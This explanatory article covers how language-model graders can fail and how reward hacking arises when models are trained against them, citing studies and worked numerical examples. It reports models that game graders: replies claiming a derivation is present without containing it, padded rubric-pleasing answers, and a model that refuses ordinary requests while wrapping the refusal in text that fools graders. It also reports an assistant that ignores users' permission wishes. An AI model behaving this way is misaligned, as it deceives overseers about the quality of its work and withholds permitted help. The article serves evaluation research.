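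Adding detail to a rubric can also make grading worse. When Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite each rubric to be clearer and more structured, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. A rewritten rubric therefore needs a new check against human ratings, even if it looks clearly better.

The people in that check also need to know the subject. Three administrative assistants without advanced writing expertise graded some of the essays, and GPT-4.1 came about 3 percentage points closer to the expert scores than they did. Dev and colleagues suggest that graders could replace or supplement non-experts, but recommend checking a grader against experts before use.

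### A repeatable grader that missed the harm

A grader can meet almost every requirement for standardisation and still be useless for its purpose. Bin Safi tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, as a grader. The weights, instructions and rubric were fixed, and random sampling was off. On one set of 900 responses to harmful requests, the model labelled none as complying.

The reference grader, a larger model whose label was the majority of three runs, labelled 128 of the 900 responses as complying. Llama labelled 96 of these as evasive and 32 as refusals, so a company relying on its labels would have concluded that its chatbot never gave harmful help. The two graders still agreed on 78% of all responses, with a kappa of 0.45, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Most of this agreement came from refusals, which made up 71.6% of the reference grader's labels.

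As with Im's grader, repeated runs would not have exposed the problem. When Bin Safi had Llama and two other small models rate each response three times with random sampling on, the number of responses they labelled as complying changed by at most three. The reference grader was better, but it also seems to have missed many complying responses. In a sample of the same responses, human annotators' labels put the share that complied at about 28%, compared with 15% for the reference grader, though the sample was small and the human figure is imprecise.

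Size alone does not explain the failure, because OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model found slightly more compliance than its 120-billion-parameter one. The small graders had to answer with a single word, and Bin Safi did not test whether reasoning first would have helped. A small model can be useful if it is trained for the task. HarmBench's 13-billion-parameter classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the responses in Mu's first dataset.

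Bin Safi's remedy, which costs nothing, is to publish how many times the grader used each label. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance is a reason to recheck the grading. The counts show when a label is almost never used, but not when the grader uses every label about as often as it should and applies them to the wrong responses. To catch that, a team can include responses that people have already confirmed as failures and see how many the grader finds.

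### Measuring a grader's biases

Statistical models can estimate more specific faults. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes analysing human and automated ratings together, with each rating depending on properties of both the rater and the reply. A simple model of this kind for pass-or-fail ratings is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + s + bL + G(d + cL)

Here p is the probability that a reply passes, a is a baseline, and s is the effect of the system that wrote the reply. L is the reply's length, and G is 1 for the grader and 0 for a person. The value of b shows how much people favour long replies, d shows how lenient the grader is overall, and c shows how much more the grader favours long replies than people do.

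Suppose people pass 70% of both short and long replies, while the grader passes 70% of short ones and 85% of long ones. With L set to 0 for short and 1 for long, b and d are 0 and c is about 0.89. A c of 0 would mean that length affects the grader's ratings no more than it affects people's. With 100 replies of each length, and treating all the ratings as independent, the 95% interval for c runs from about 0 to 1.8, so even 200 replies can leave it unclear whether a bias of this size is real.

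The team can use the same method to check whether the grader favours one system more than people do, by replacing length with the system that wrote the reply. The model estimates the systems' scores and the grader's biases together, with uncertainty for both, so the team doesn't need a separate study of its grader. The method requires human ratings for comparison and can only detect biases that someone has thought to include.

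### Comparable scores that measure the wrong thing

A standard grader may not measure what a team wrote its scenarios to test. Suppose a published customer-service grader rates replies from 1 to 5 for courtesy and for how well they resolve the customer's request. It gives 5 to a reply that politely grants a refund and 4 to one that politely refuses. A team uses it to score replies to 20 refund requests, all of which policy says to refuse. An assistant that grants 5 of the refunds averages 4.25, and one that refuses them all averages 4.00. Anyone who repeats the test with this grader will get the same wrong ranking.

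VERA-MH has a milder version of this problem. To treat all chatbots alike, it rates only the text of the conversation. A company that shows at-risk users a pop-up with a helpline number, or passes them to a human outside the chat, gets no credit. The scores are comparable between models, but they may understate the safety of a whole product.

The refund team can report both a standard grader's score, for readers who want to compare assistants, and a separate figure for how often its own assistant broke the refund policy. It can also standardise its own rubric, as happened with VERA-MH, which began as one company's rubric. To do this, the team would publish every component, check the grader's scores against human ratings, and then leave the grader unchanged.

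In its official guidance, the Network advises evaluators always to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when comparing outputs. But it also warns that automation can draw them towards qualities that are easy for a machine to score and away from the ones they care about. It therefore recommends deciding deliberately whether to automate grading, then checking the automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests considering several graders or rubrics, and prediction-powered inference.

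If evaluators refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, the Network asks them to record each change and its effect on the results, and to adjust their procedure using separate data from the final test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. The refund team would then have only four to six scenarios for its final test, far too few for a useful score, so it would need to write more.

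UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) describes this guidance as the Network's first best practice document. The guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many scores from custom reward functions, including the refund team's, come from tests of the second kind. The advice on graders still makes sense for these tests, but a team can't claim that the guidance covers them.

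The Network built on a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so an evaluator who cites AI 800-2 is citing preliminary advice. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of 22 February 2027. That draft covers a different kind of evaluation, uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

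## What happens to the score when the model is trained on it

A team can check a grader only on replies that already exist. If the grader's ratings then become the training reward, the model learns to write different replies, and the grader may be much less accurate on those. The score can keep rising after the quality it was meant to track stops improving or starts to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation or, more loosely, reward hacking. To detect it, they use a training grader to supply the reward and a separate reference grader only to check the results.

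### Why training selects for a grader's errors

The simplest way to optimise against a grader is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. A model writes n replies to one request, the grader scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. That reply usually scores highest partly because it is better than the others and partly because the grader overrated it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a simple case. If a score is the sum of quality and error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves, then on average

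gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is variance. The fraction is the reliability of a single score. If both variances are 1, the top-scoring reply out of 16 scores about 2.5 points above the average reply, but its quality is only 1.25 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is error.

This kind of error exaggerates an improvement but cannot turn it into a decline, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. Quality can fall only if the link between score and quality changes as the replies change. Gao and colleagues give reply length as an example. Longer replies may be better among those a reward model learned from, so it gives them higher scores. Training on that score then produces replies far longer than any of those, and the extra length no longer helps the reader.

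Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times, and each round changes the replies that the next round starts from. Grading mistakes that follow a pattern do much more harm here than purely random ones. Random mistakes do limited damage because the model can't learn from mistakes that nothing in a reply predicts.

Suppose the refund assistant writes 100 replies, of which 50 are acceptable and 50 grant a forbidden refund. The grader passes 45 of the good replies and 15 of the bad ones, so a quarter of the rewarded replies grant a forbidden refund. Suppose also that those 15 replies all describe the refund as an exception that the policy allows, although the policy allows none, and that the grader passes every reply that makes this claim. The model then earns a reward whenever it grants a forbidden refund with this claim, and nothing when it grants one without it. Training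 will therefore make the claim more common, and the grader will miss a larger share of the bad replies.

### A 20-point gain without any improvement

In this example, the grader's specificity (the share of bad replies that it fails) is simply the share of bad replies without the phrase. Before training, 35 of the 50 bad replies lack it, so specificity is 0.70. If the phrase spreads to 35 of every 50 bad replies, specificity falls to 0.30. If half the replies are still good after training, the observed pass rate rises from 0.60 to

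0.90 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.80

These are the refund team's two pass rates, so the whole gain from 60% to 80% can come from a change in the grader's errors, even if the assistant handles half the requests correctly throughout. A real assistant would probably also learn to refuse more often, but the observed rates cannot show how much of the gain came from that.

| | Before training | After training |
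|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 60% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with a perfect rater | 80% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A team that checked its grader before training would have found a kappa of 0.60 and might reasonably have trusted the grader. Correcting the pass rates with the error rates from before training makes the estimate worse, giving a gain of 33 points when the true gain is zero. The error rates from after training would give the right answer, but the team can learn them only by having people rate some of the new replies.

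### Why new scenarios do not reveal it

The usual precaution against a misleading test result is to test on scenarios the model has not seen. This protects against memorisation, where a model has learned the right responses to particular scenarios and does no better on others, but not against over-optimisation, because a phrase that misleads the grader about one refund request will mislead it about the next.

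| Test | Model that memorised its training scenarios | Model that learned to mislead its grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios, training grader | High score | High score |
| New scenarios, training grader | Low score | High score |
| New scenarios, accurate reference grader | Low score | Low score |

More data does not help either. If the refund team ran 500 new requests through both versions of the assistant, it would find the same 20-point gain with a very small p-value. The scores would really differ, but not because the assistant had become better at handling refunds.

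In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several models with small graders that score replies from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. On 1,000 prompts held out of training, most of the models eventually got the maximum of 9 from the grader used to train them. Their scores from a larger reference grader rose at first and then dropped sharply.

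### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this pattern for language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure how quality changed.

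Quality rose, peaked and fell while the training score kept rising. They described the curve with two formulas, one for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n sampling: quality gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the original model. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and the gain is gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

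Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the decline, although adding data made almost no difference below about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. A trained model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between training score and measured quality was about the same for both.

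Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a divergence of K from the original model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may cause a decline. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used a reference reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They covered best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting method, but not reinforcement learning.

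### Weak and strong training graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked whether written rubrics have the same problem as the learned reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria a reply met, and in others the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference and was not used in training.

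With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its replies to 300 test questions every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

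If the training grader newly credits criteria worth 100 points, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 40 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is cautious because a credit counts as an error only if every panel member rejects it.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training, medical / science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
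| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, no panel member would have given about two thirds of the credit the model gained between checks. This share could have risen partly because real improvements were running out, which would make errors a larger share of new credits even if their number stayed the same. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

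The graders made 53,447 such errors across the four main runs, split about evenly among three types. The grader gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, counted a point the reply never stated, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. In the first type, for instance, a criterion might require a reply to recommend a test and explain why, and the grader would give full credit for the recommendation alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same.

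HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, gave an outside check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded the replies to 1,000 of its prompts:

| Training grader | Before training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 (step 450) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 (step 450) |

The run with the weak grader lost about 19% of its gain after the peak, according to the paper's table of scores, though the paper's text gives 25%. The weak grader was still useful, because the model ended well above its starting point. An evaluator who relied on the training score would have missed the peak, because that score was highest at or near the end of every run.

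Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

### Better grading of an incomplete rubric

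A more accurate grader cannot make up for criteria that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the medical model trained with the strong grader to replies from the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, they preferred the trained model when using the rubric and the original when not using it.

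The judges without the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward a reply for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily create this imbalance by accident, because it's possible to list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might be wrong or padded.

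During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the first change added 13.4 points to the score out of 100 and the second subtracted 0.2. Failing every avoidance criterion would have lowered the trained model's score by only 4.4 points, a third of what it gained on inclusion criteria. Average reply length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

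The imbalance is a likely but unproven cause, because nobody has yet trained a model on the same rubrics with a different balance. The judges without the rubric were also told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate reply, which may have widened the gap. The result was milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is on avoidance. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points there instead of 1.02, and the two kinds of judgement conflicted in this way on 33% of untied prompts instead of 70%.

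### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a clearer decline and tried to prevent it. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' replies to questions from other benchmarks with different rubrics.

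In the medical run with the largest model, the training grader's score rose to 72%. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The decline was steeper in science, where the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference grader would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training score rose. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover a reference grader whose errors change as the replies change.

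Their figures for individual criteria show that the training grader had become poor by step 600 of the medical run. It accepted 87.7% of the desirable criteria, while the reference grader accepted 48.7%. 41.5% were accepted only by the training grader and 2.5% only by the reference grader. If the reference grader is right, the training grader had a sensitivity of 0.95 but a specificity of only 0.19, lower than the 0.30 in the refund example, and it passed about four in five of the criteria that the replies did not meet.

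Yang and colleagues reasoned that a trick pays off most when the same criterion earns a reward at every step. They therefore removed a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, scored all replies to a prompt on the criteria that remained, and used the full rubric for testing. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference scores were:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, average for steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average for steps 400–600 |
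|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

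The seven-point gain in science is fairly convincing, but the smaller medical gains are not, because results can vary between runs and nearly every setting had only one training run. In the exception, two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run with the full rubric averaged 23.2%, so the reported three-point gain appears only in the first of the two runs. A variant that drops similar criteria together beat ordinary dropping in one pair of these runs and lost in the other.

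Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The two teams trained models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest current models is unknown.

### Replies that only claim to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example of what a model can learn from a lenient grader. They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model, which had been shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. They then trained it further on science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. One test question asked for the derivation of a physics formula. The reply included claims that the derivation was there, that every section was clearly labelled and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, but it did not include the derivation. The grader gave it full marks. A reply from a comparison run did contain formulas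 and scored 0.648.

After 600 training steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's replies as containing claims of correctness. Wang and colleagues had the same grader score the flagged replies again, with instructions to ignore these claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average over all replies fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the comparison run, where the model had first learned from a larger model's word-by-word feedback on its own replies, the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. It could hardly have fallen further, because the search had flagged only 1.7% of that run's replies and the others kept their original scores.

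Half of the first model's score therefore depended on the grader's instructions, although the grader did not change. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight replies also got full marks under the original score, so it could no longer be used to tell them apart.

The stricter instructions worked because the researchers had already seen what the replies looked like, but those instructions may miss other kinds of replies that earn undeserved high marks. In another run, where the larger model was not instructed to maximise the score, the trained model began to write outlines of what an answer should discuss instead of answering. The grader gave these outlines high marks too. Wang and colleagues needed a different search to find them, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

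### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

A team may not be able to choose a safe training grader by measuring its accuracy first. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 ratings in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. The gap was only four to six points, but training with the two graders gave very different results.

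Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They made ten reward models of different quality by reversing different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore some guide to the result, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

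Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of language models trained with those reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce stronger language models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a low benchmark score roughly predicted poor training results, but all reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models or were trained on different prompts, and an accuracy score measures neither mismatch.

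An accuracy check can miss the problem because it averages over ordinary replies, while training may move the model towards replies that were rare in the check or absent from it. The grader's reasons may be more informative than its verdicts, since a grader that is right for the wrong reasons is likely to fail when the replies change. *R-Align* (2026) measured both how often graders' verdicts were right and how well their reasons matched reference reasons. The measure that included reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of training, while accuracy on verdicts alone predicted them only weakly.

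### Replies that mislead the reference grader too

All these studies use one model to expose the errors of another, so the reference grader has to be better in some way. In the comparison with experts, the members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3, only slightly higher than the strong training grader. Much of the panel's value came from being kept out of training, so the model was not directly rewarded for misleading it. The experts rated replies from older GPT-4 models, so nobody has checked the panel against people on the trained model's replies.

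Liu and colleagues found that keeping a reference grader out of the reward is not always enough. Their reference grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which also rated the examples that their smaller training graders learned from. Some training graders gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Before using them, the researchers measured their agreement with the reference grader on 738 examples:

| Training grader | Alpha with reference grader | Reference score of the trained models |
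|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from reference grader | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from reference grader | 0.89 | Kept rising |

An alpha of 0.90 is well above the usual minimum of 0.80, but it did not prevent over-optimisation. The third and fourth graders had almost identical alphas but led to opposite results.

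The high scores in the last two rows do not reflect good replies. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained with the 4B reasoning grader. The model consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and surrounded the refusal with text that led graders to rate it as correct. The training grader had learned to reason like the reference grader, so replies that misled one also misled the other.

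The trick also worked on an unrelated grader. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of replies, the same model scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left deliberate manipulation of the grader out of their analysis because they thought models were then too weak for it, but by 2026 a small model could learn replies that misled much larger graders.

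Liu and colleagues tried to fix the reference grader by rewriting its instructions, including rules aimed at this trick, but it still missed the pattern. The problem was obvious to the people who read the replies.

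## How to keep the evaluation separate from the training reward

Evaluating with a second grader that was kept out of training separates only one part of the evaluation from the training reward. A team can also change the scenarios, the rubric, who writes the rubric and the kind of evidence, for example by checking what happened in the customer's account instead of rating the reply.

### What each kind of separation exposes

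| What the team changes | Error this can expose | Error this can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Memorised responses | Tricks that work in any scenario |
| Grader model | Mistakes peculiar to the training grader | Mistakes that both graders make, and gaps in the rubric |
| Rubric | Qualities that the training rubric leaves out | Qualities that its author never thinks of |
| Rubric author | One author's idea of a good reply | Ideas that both authors share |
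| Kind of evidence | Replies that look right but lead to the wrong result | Anything the result does not record, such as rudeness |

Changing one part of the evaluation at a time shows where an error comes from. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their reference panel the same replies and rubrics as the training grader, so any difference between the scores had to come from the graders. Because the panel used the same rubrics, it could not reveal gaps in them. Those gaps appeared only when judges compared replies without a rubric, and in all four main runs the judges preferred the original model overall.

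Writing a new rubric for the evaluation helps less if the same person or model also wrote the training rubric. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with rubric ratings of each reasoning step. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for all of the roughly 16,000 problems. The researchers acknowledge that these rubrics may share GPT-5's preferences and omissions. A second set by GPT-5 would probably have the same gaps. They evaluated the trained models on the correctness of final answers, which does not depend on any rubric.

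Scoring only the final answer also misses faulty reasoning. A language model checked 1,000 solutions from an untrained model step by step, and it judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the correct final answer.

### Why graders from different families still share errors

Teams usually choose a reference grader from a different developer, which helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling online shopping products, used 21 combinations of grader model and prompt. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, a panel of any size is worth at most 1.9 and 2.9 independent graders respectively (1 divided by the average correlation). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 graders were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent graders on three sets of language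 questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine graders from seven families. In the main test, they labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were "contradiction" labels where people saw no contradiction. Giving more weight to the better graders recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

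Models probably share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Gehrmann asked several models whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, but each matched the human label on only 70% to 74%, so they must have made the same error on more than a fifth of the summaries.

Two graders can also both measure the wrong thing. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) tested assistants that act without being asked, such as one that books study sessions in a user's calendar. Graders from Alibaba and Google rated how much the user would trust each assistant. Their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the assistant did its tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.6 out of 5 for perceived competence, although it respected the user's wishes about when to ask permission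 only 52% of the time.

In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant stopped asking permission, even though its work was still correct. The comparison is indirect because the participants read scripted scenarios, while the graders rated real runs. But if both graders reward competent work and overlook a breach of instructions, comparing their scores will not reveal the problem.

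### Choosing a checkpoint turns the reference grader into a target

During training, teams save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that the reference grader scores highest. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and the chosen checkpoint's score overstates its quality in the same way.

Suppose a team saves 30 checkpoints that all have a true pass rate of 70%, and tests each on its own 100 scenarios. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the highest of the 30 is on average about two standard errors too high, or about 79%. If all the checkpoints face the same scenarios, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the highest score overstates the true pass rate by less.

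Testing the winning checkpoint on new scenarios removes the effect of luck but not of the grader's own mistakes, because the selection favours checkpoints that the grader overrates. Choosing once among 30 checkpoints probably does little harm. But a team may also use the same grader to choose its training data, rubric wording and learning settings, and build each version of the model on the last winner. After a few hundred such choices, the team is in effect training the model on the reference grader, though more slowly than if it used the grader's scores as the reward.

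Selecting a checkpoint with the reference grader can still be worthwhile. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs with their largest model, the best checkpoints with and without rubric dropout scored within 0.6 points of each other, so stopping at the right moment would have helped about as much as dropout did. But the reference grader's score for a checkpoint it was used to select would no longer be independent.

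A careful team needs one grader for training, a reference grader for choosing checkpoints, and a third rater that it uses only once, on new scenarios, to produce the published result. People are the best choice for the third rater.

### Checks during training

The simplest check is to have the training grader and a separate reference grader score the same replies at regular intervals, as Yang and colleagues did. Their reference grader cost 20 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the training grader, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for every training reply. A training score that rises while the reference score falls is a warning sign. Because this pattern could also reflect a change in the reference grader's errors, they examined which criteria the training grader over-credited and how the replies had changed. They found signs of formulaic shortcuts in both.

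Counting phrases takes almost no effort. When Xie and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary rubric reward, its average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4. Nearly half of the trained model's solutions went round in loops, and only 24% of those reached the right answer, compared with 53% of the others.

People can also rate a sample of the replies. Xie and colleagues took ten solutions from each of ten points between training steps 20 and 200, with 664 rubric criteria in total. Two of the researchers rated them, and the training grader agreed with their ratings on 89.3% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. Sampling throughout training is the right approach, because early replies would not include any tricks the model learned later.

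However, the published figure combines all ten points, which could hide a decline. Agreement could fall from 95% in the first half of training to 84% in the second and still average about 89%. Each point has only about 66 criteria, so agreement at any one point would be uncertain by at least 7 percentage points. Comparing the two halves, with about 330 criteria each, would be enough to detect an 11-point fall. Raters from outside the team would also make the check more convincing.

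The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found in the model's own probabilities needs neither people nor a second grader. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is e^−0.3 (about 74%) as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns the rubric.

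Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise during training will correlate strongly anyway, so their turning points are better evidence. With the weak training grader, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score kept rising.

With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model. The signal can therefore show when a model has stopped learning its rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it indicates when to stop training but doesn't provide a score to publish.

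### A study with similar graders for reward and evaluation

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two models to play characters in a detective game. Language models graded the role-playing in both training and testing. The training grader was DeepSeek-V3, according to the paper's appendix, and the main test grader was DeepSeek-R1, from the same developer.

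To support this choice, the researchers compared three graders (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with one another and with people, on 100 examples of each task:

| | Explaining the murder | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa among the three graders | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Rank correlation between the graders' average and people | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Replies that people rated highly also tended to get high scores from the graders. The graders may agree with one another partly because they make the same errors.

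Neither figure shows whether training improved the role-playing. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's role-playing score from 4.76 to 6.35 out of 10 and the larger one's from 5.12 to 6.82. If the graders overrated every reply from the trained models by 1.6 points, most or all of these gains would be grading error, yet the graders' scores could still have a correlation of 0.62 with people's. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the graders' errors on replies from before and after reinforcement learning, but they don't report this comparison.

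Other results in the paper are more convincing because they do not depend on a grader's opinion. The smaller model identified the murderer in 35% of final votes, up from 20% before any training, and the larger one in 37%, up from 26%. The larger model's role-playing score, by contrast, ended slightly below the 7.11 it had before any training.

### When reusing the reward is sound

Some reward functions measure the goal itself. A proof verifier accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model cannot gain by sounding convincing. Winning at chess is good evidence of skill even if the player was trained only to win. Gehrmann treats tasks with checkable answers as a separate case, where a grader mostly has to match an answer to a known one.

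An evaluation that uses an exact checker still needs new problems, because a model can memorise old ones. Someone also has to confirm that the parser extracts the answer correctly, or that the formal statement expresses the theorem people wanted to prove.

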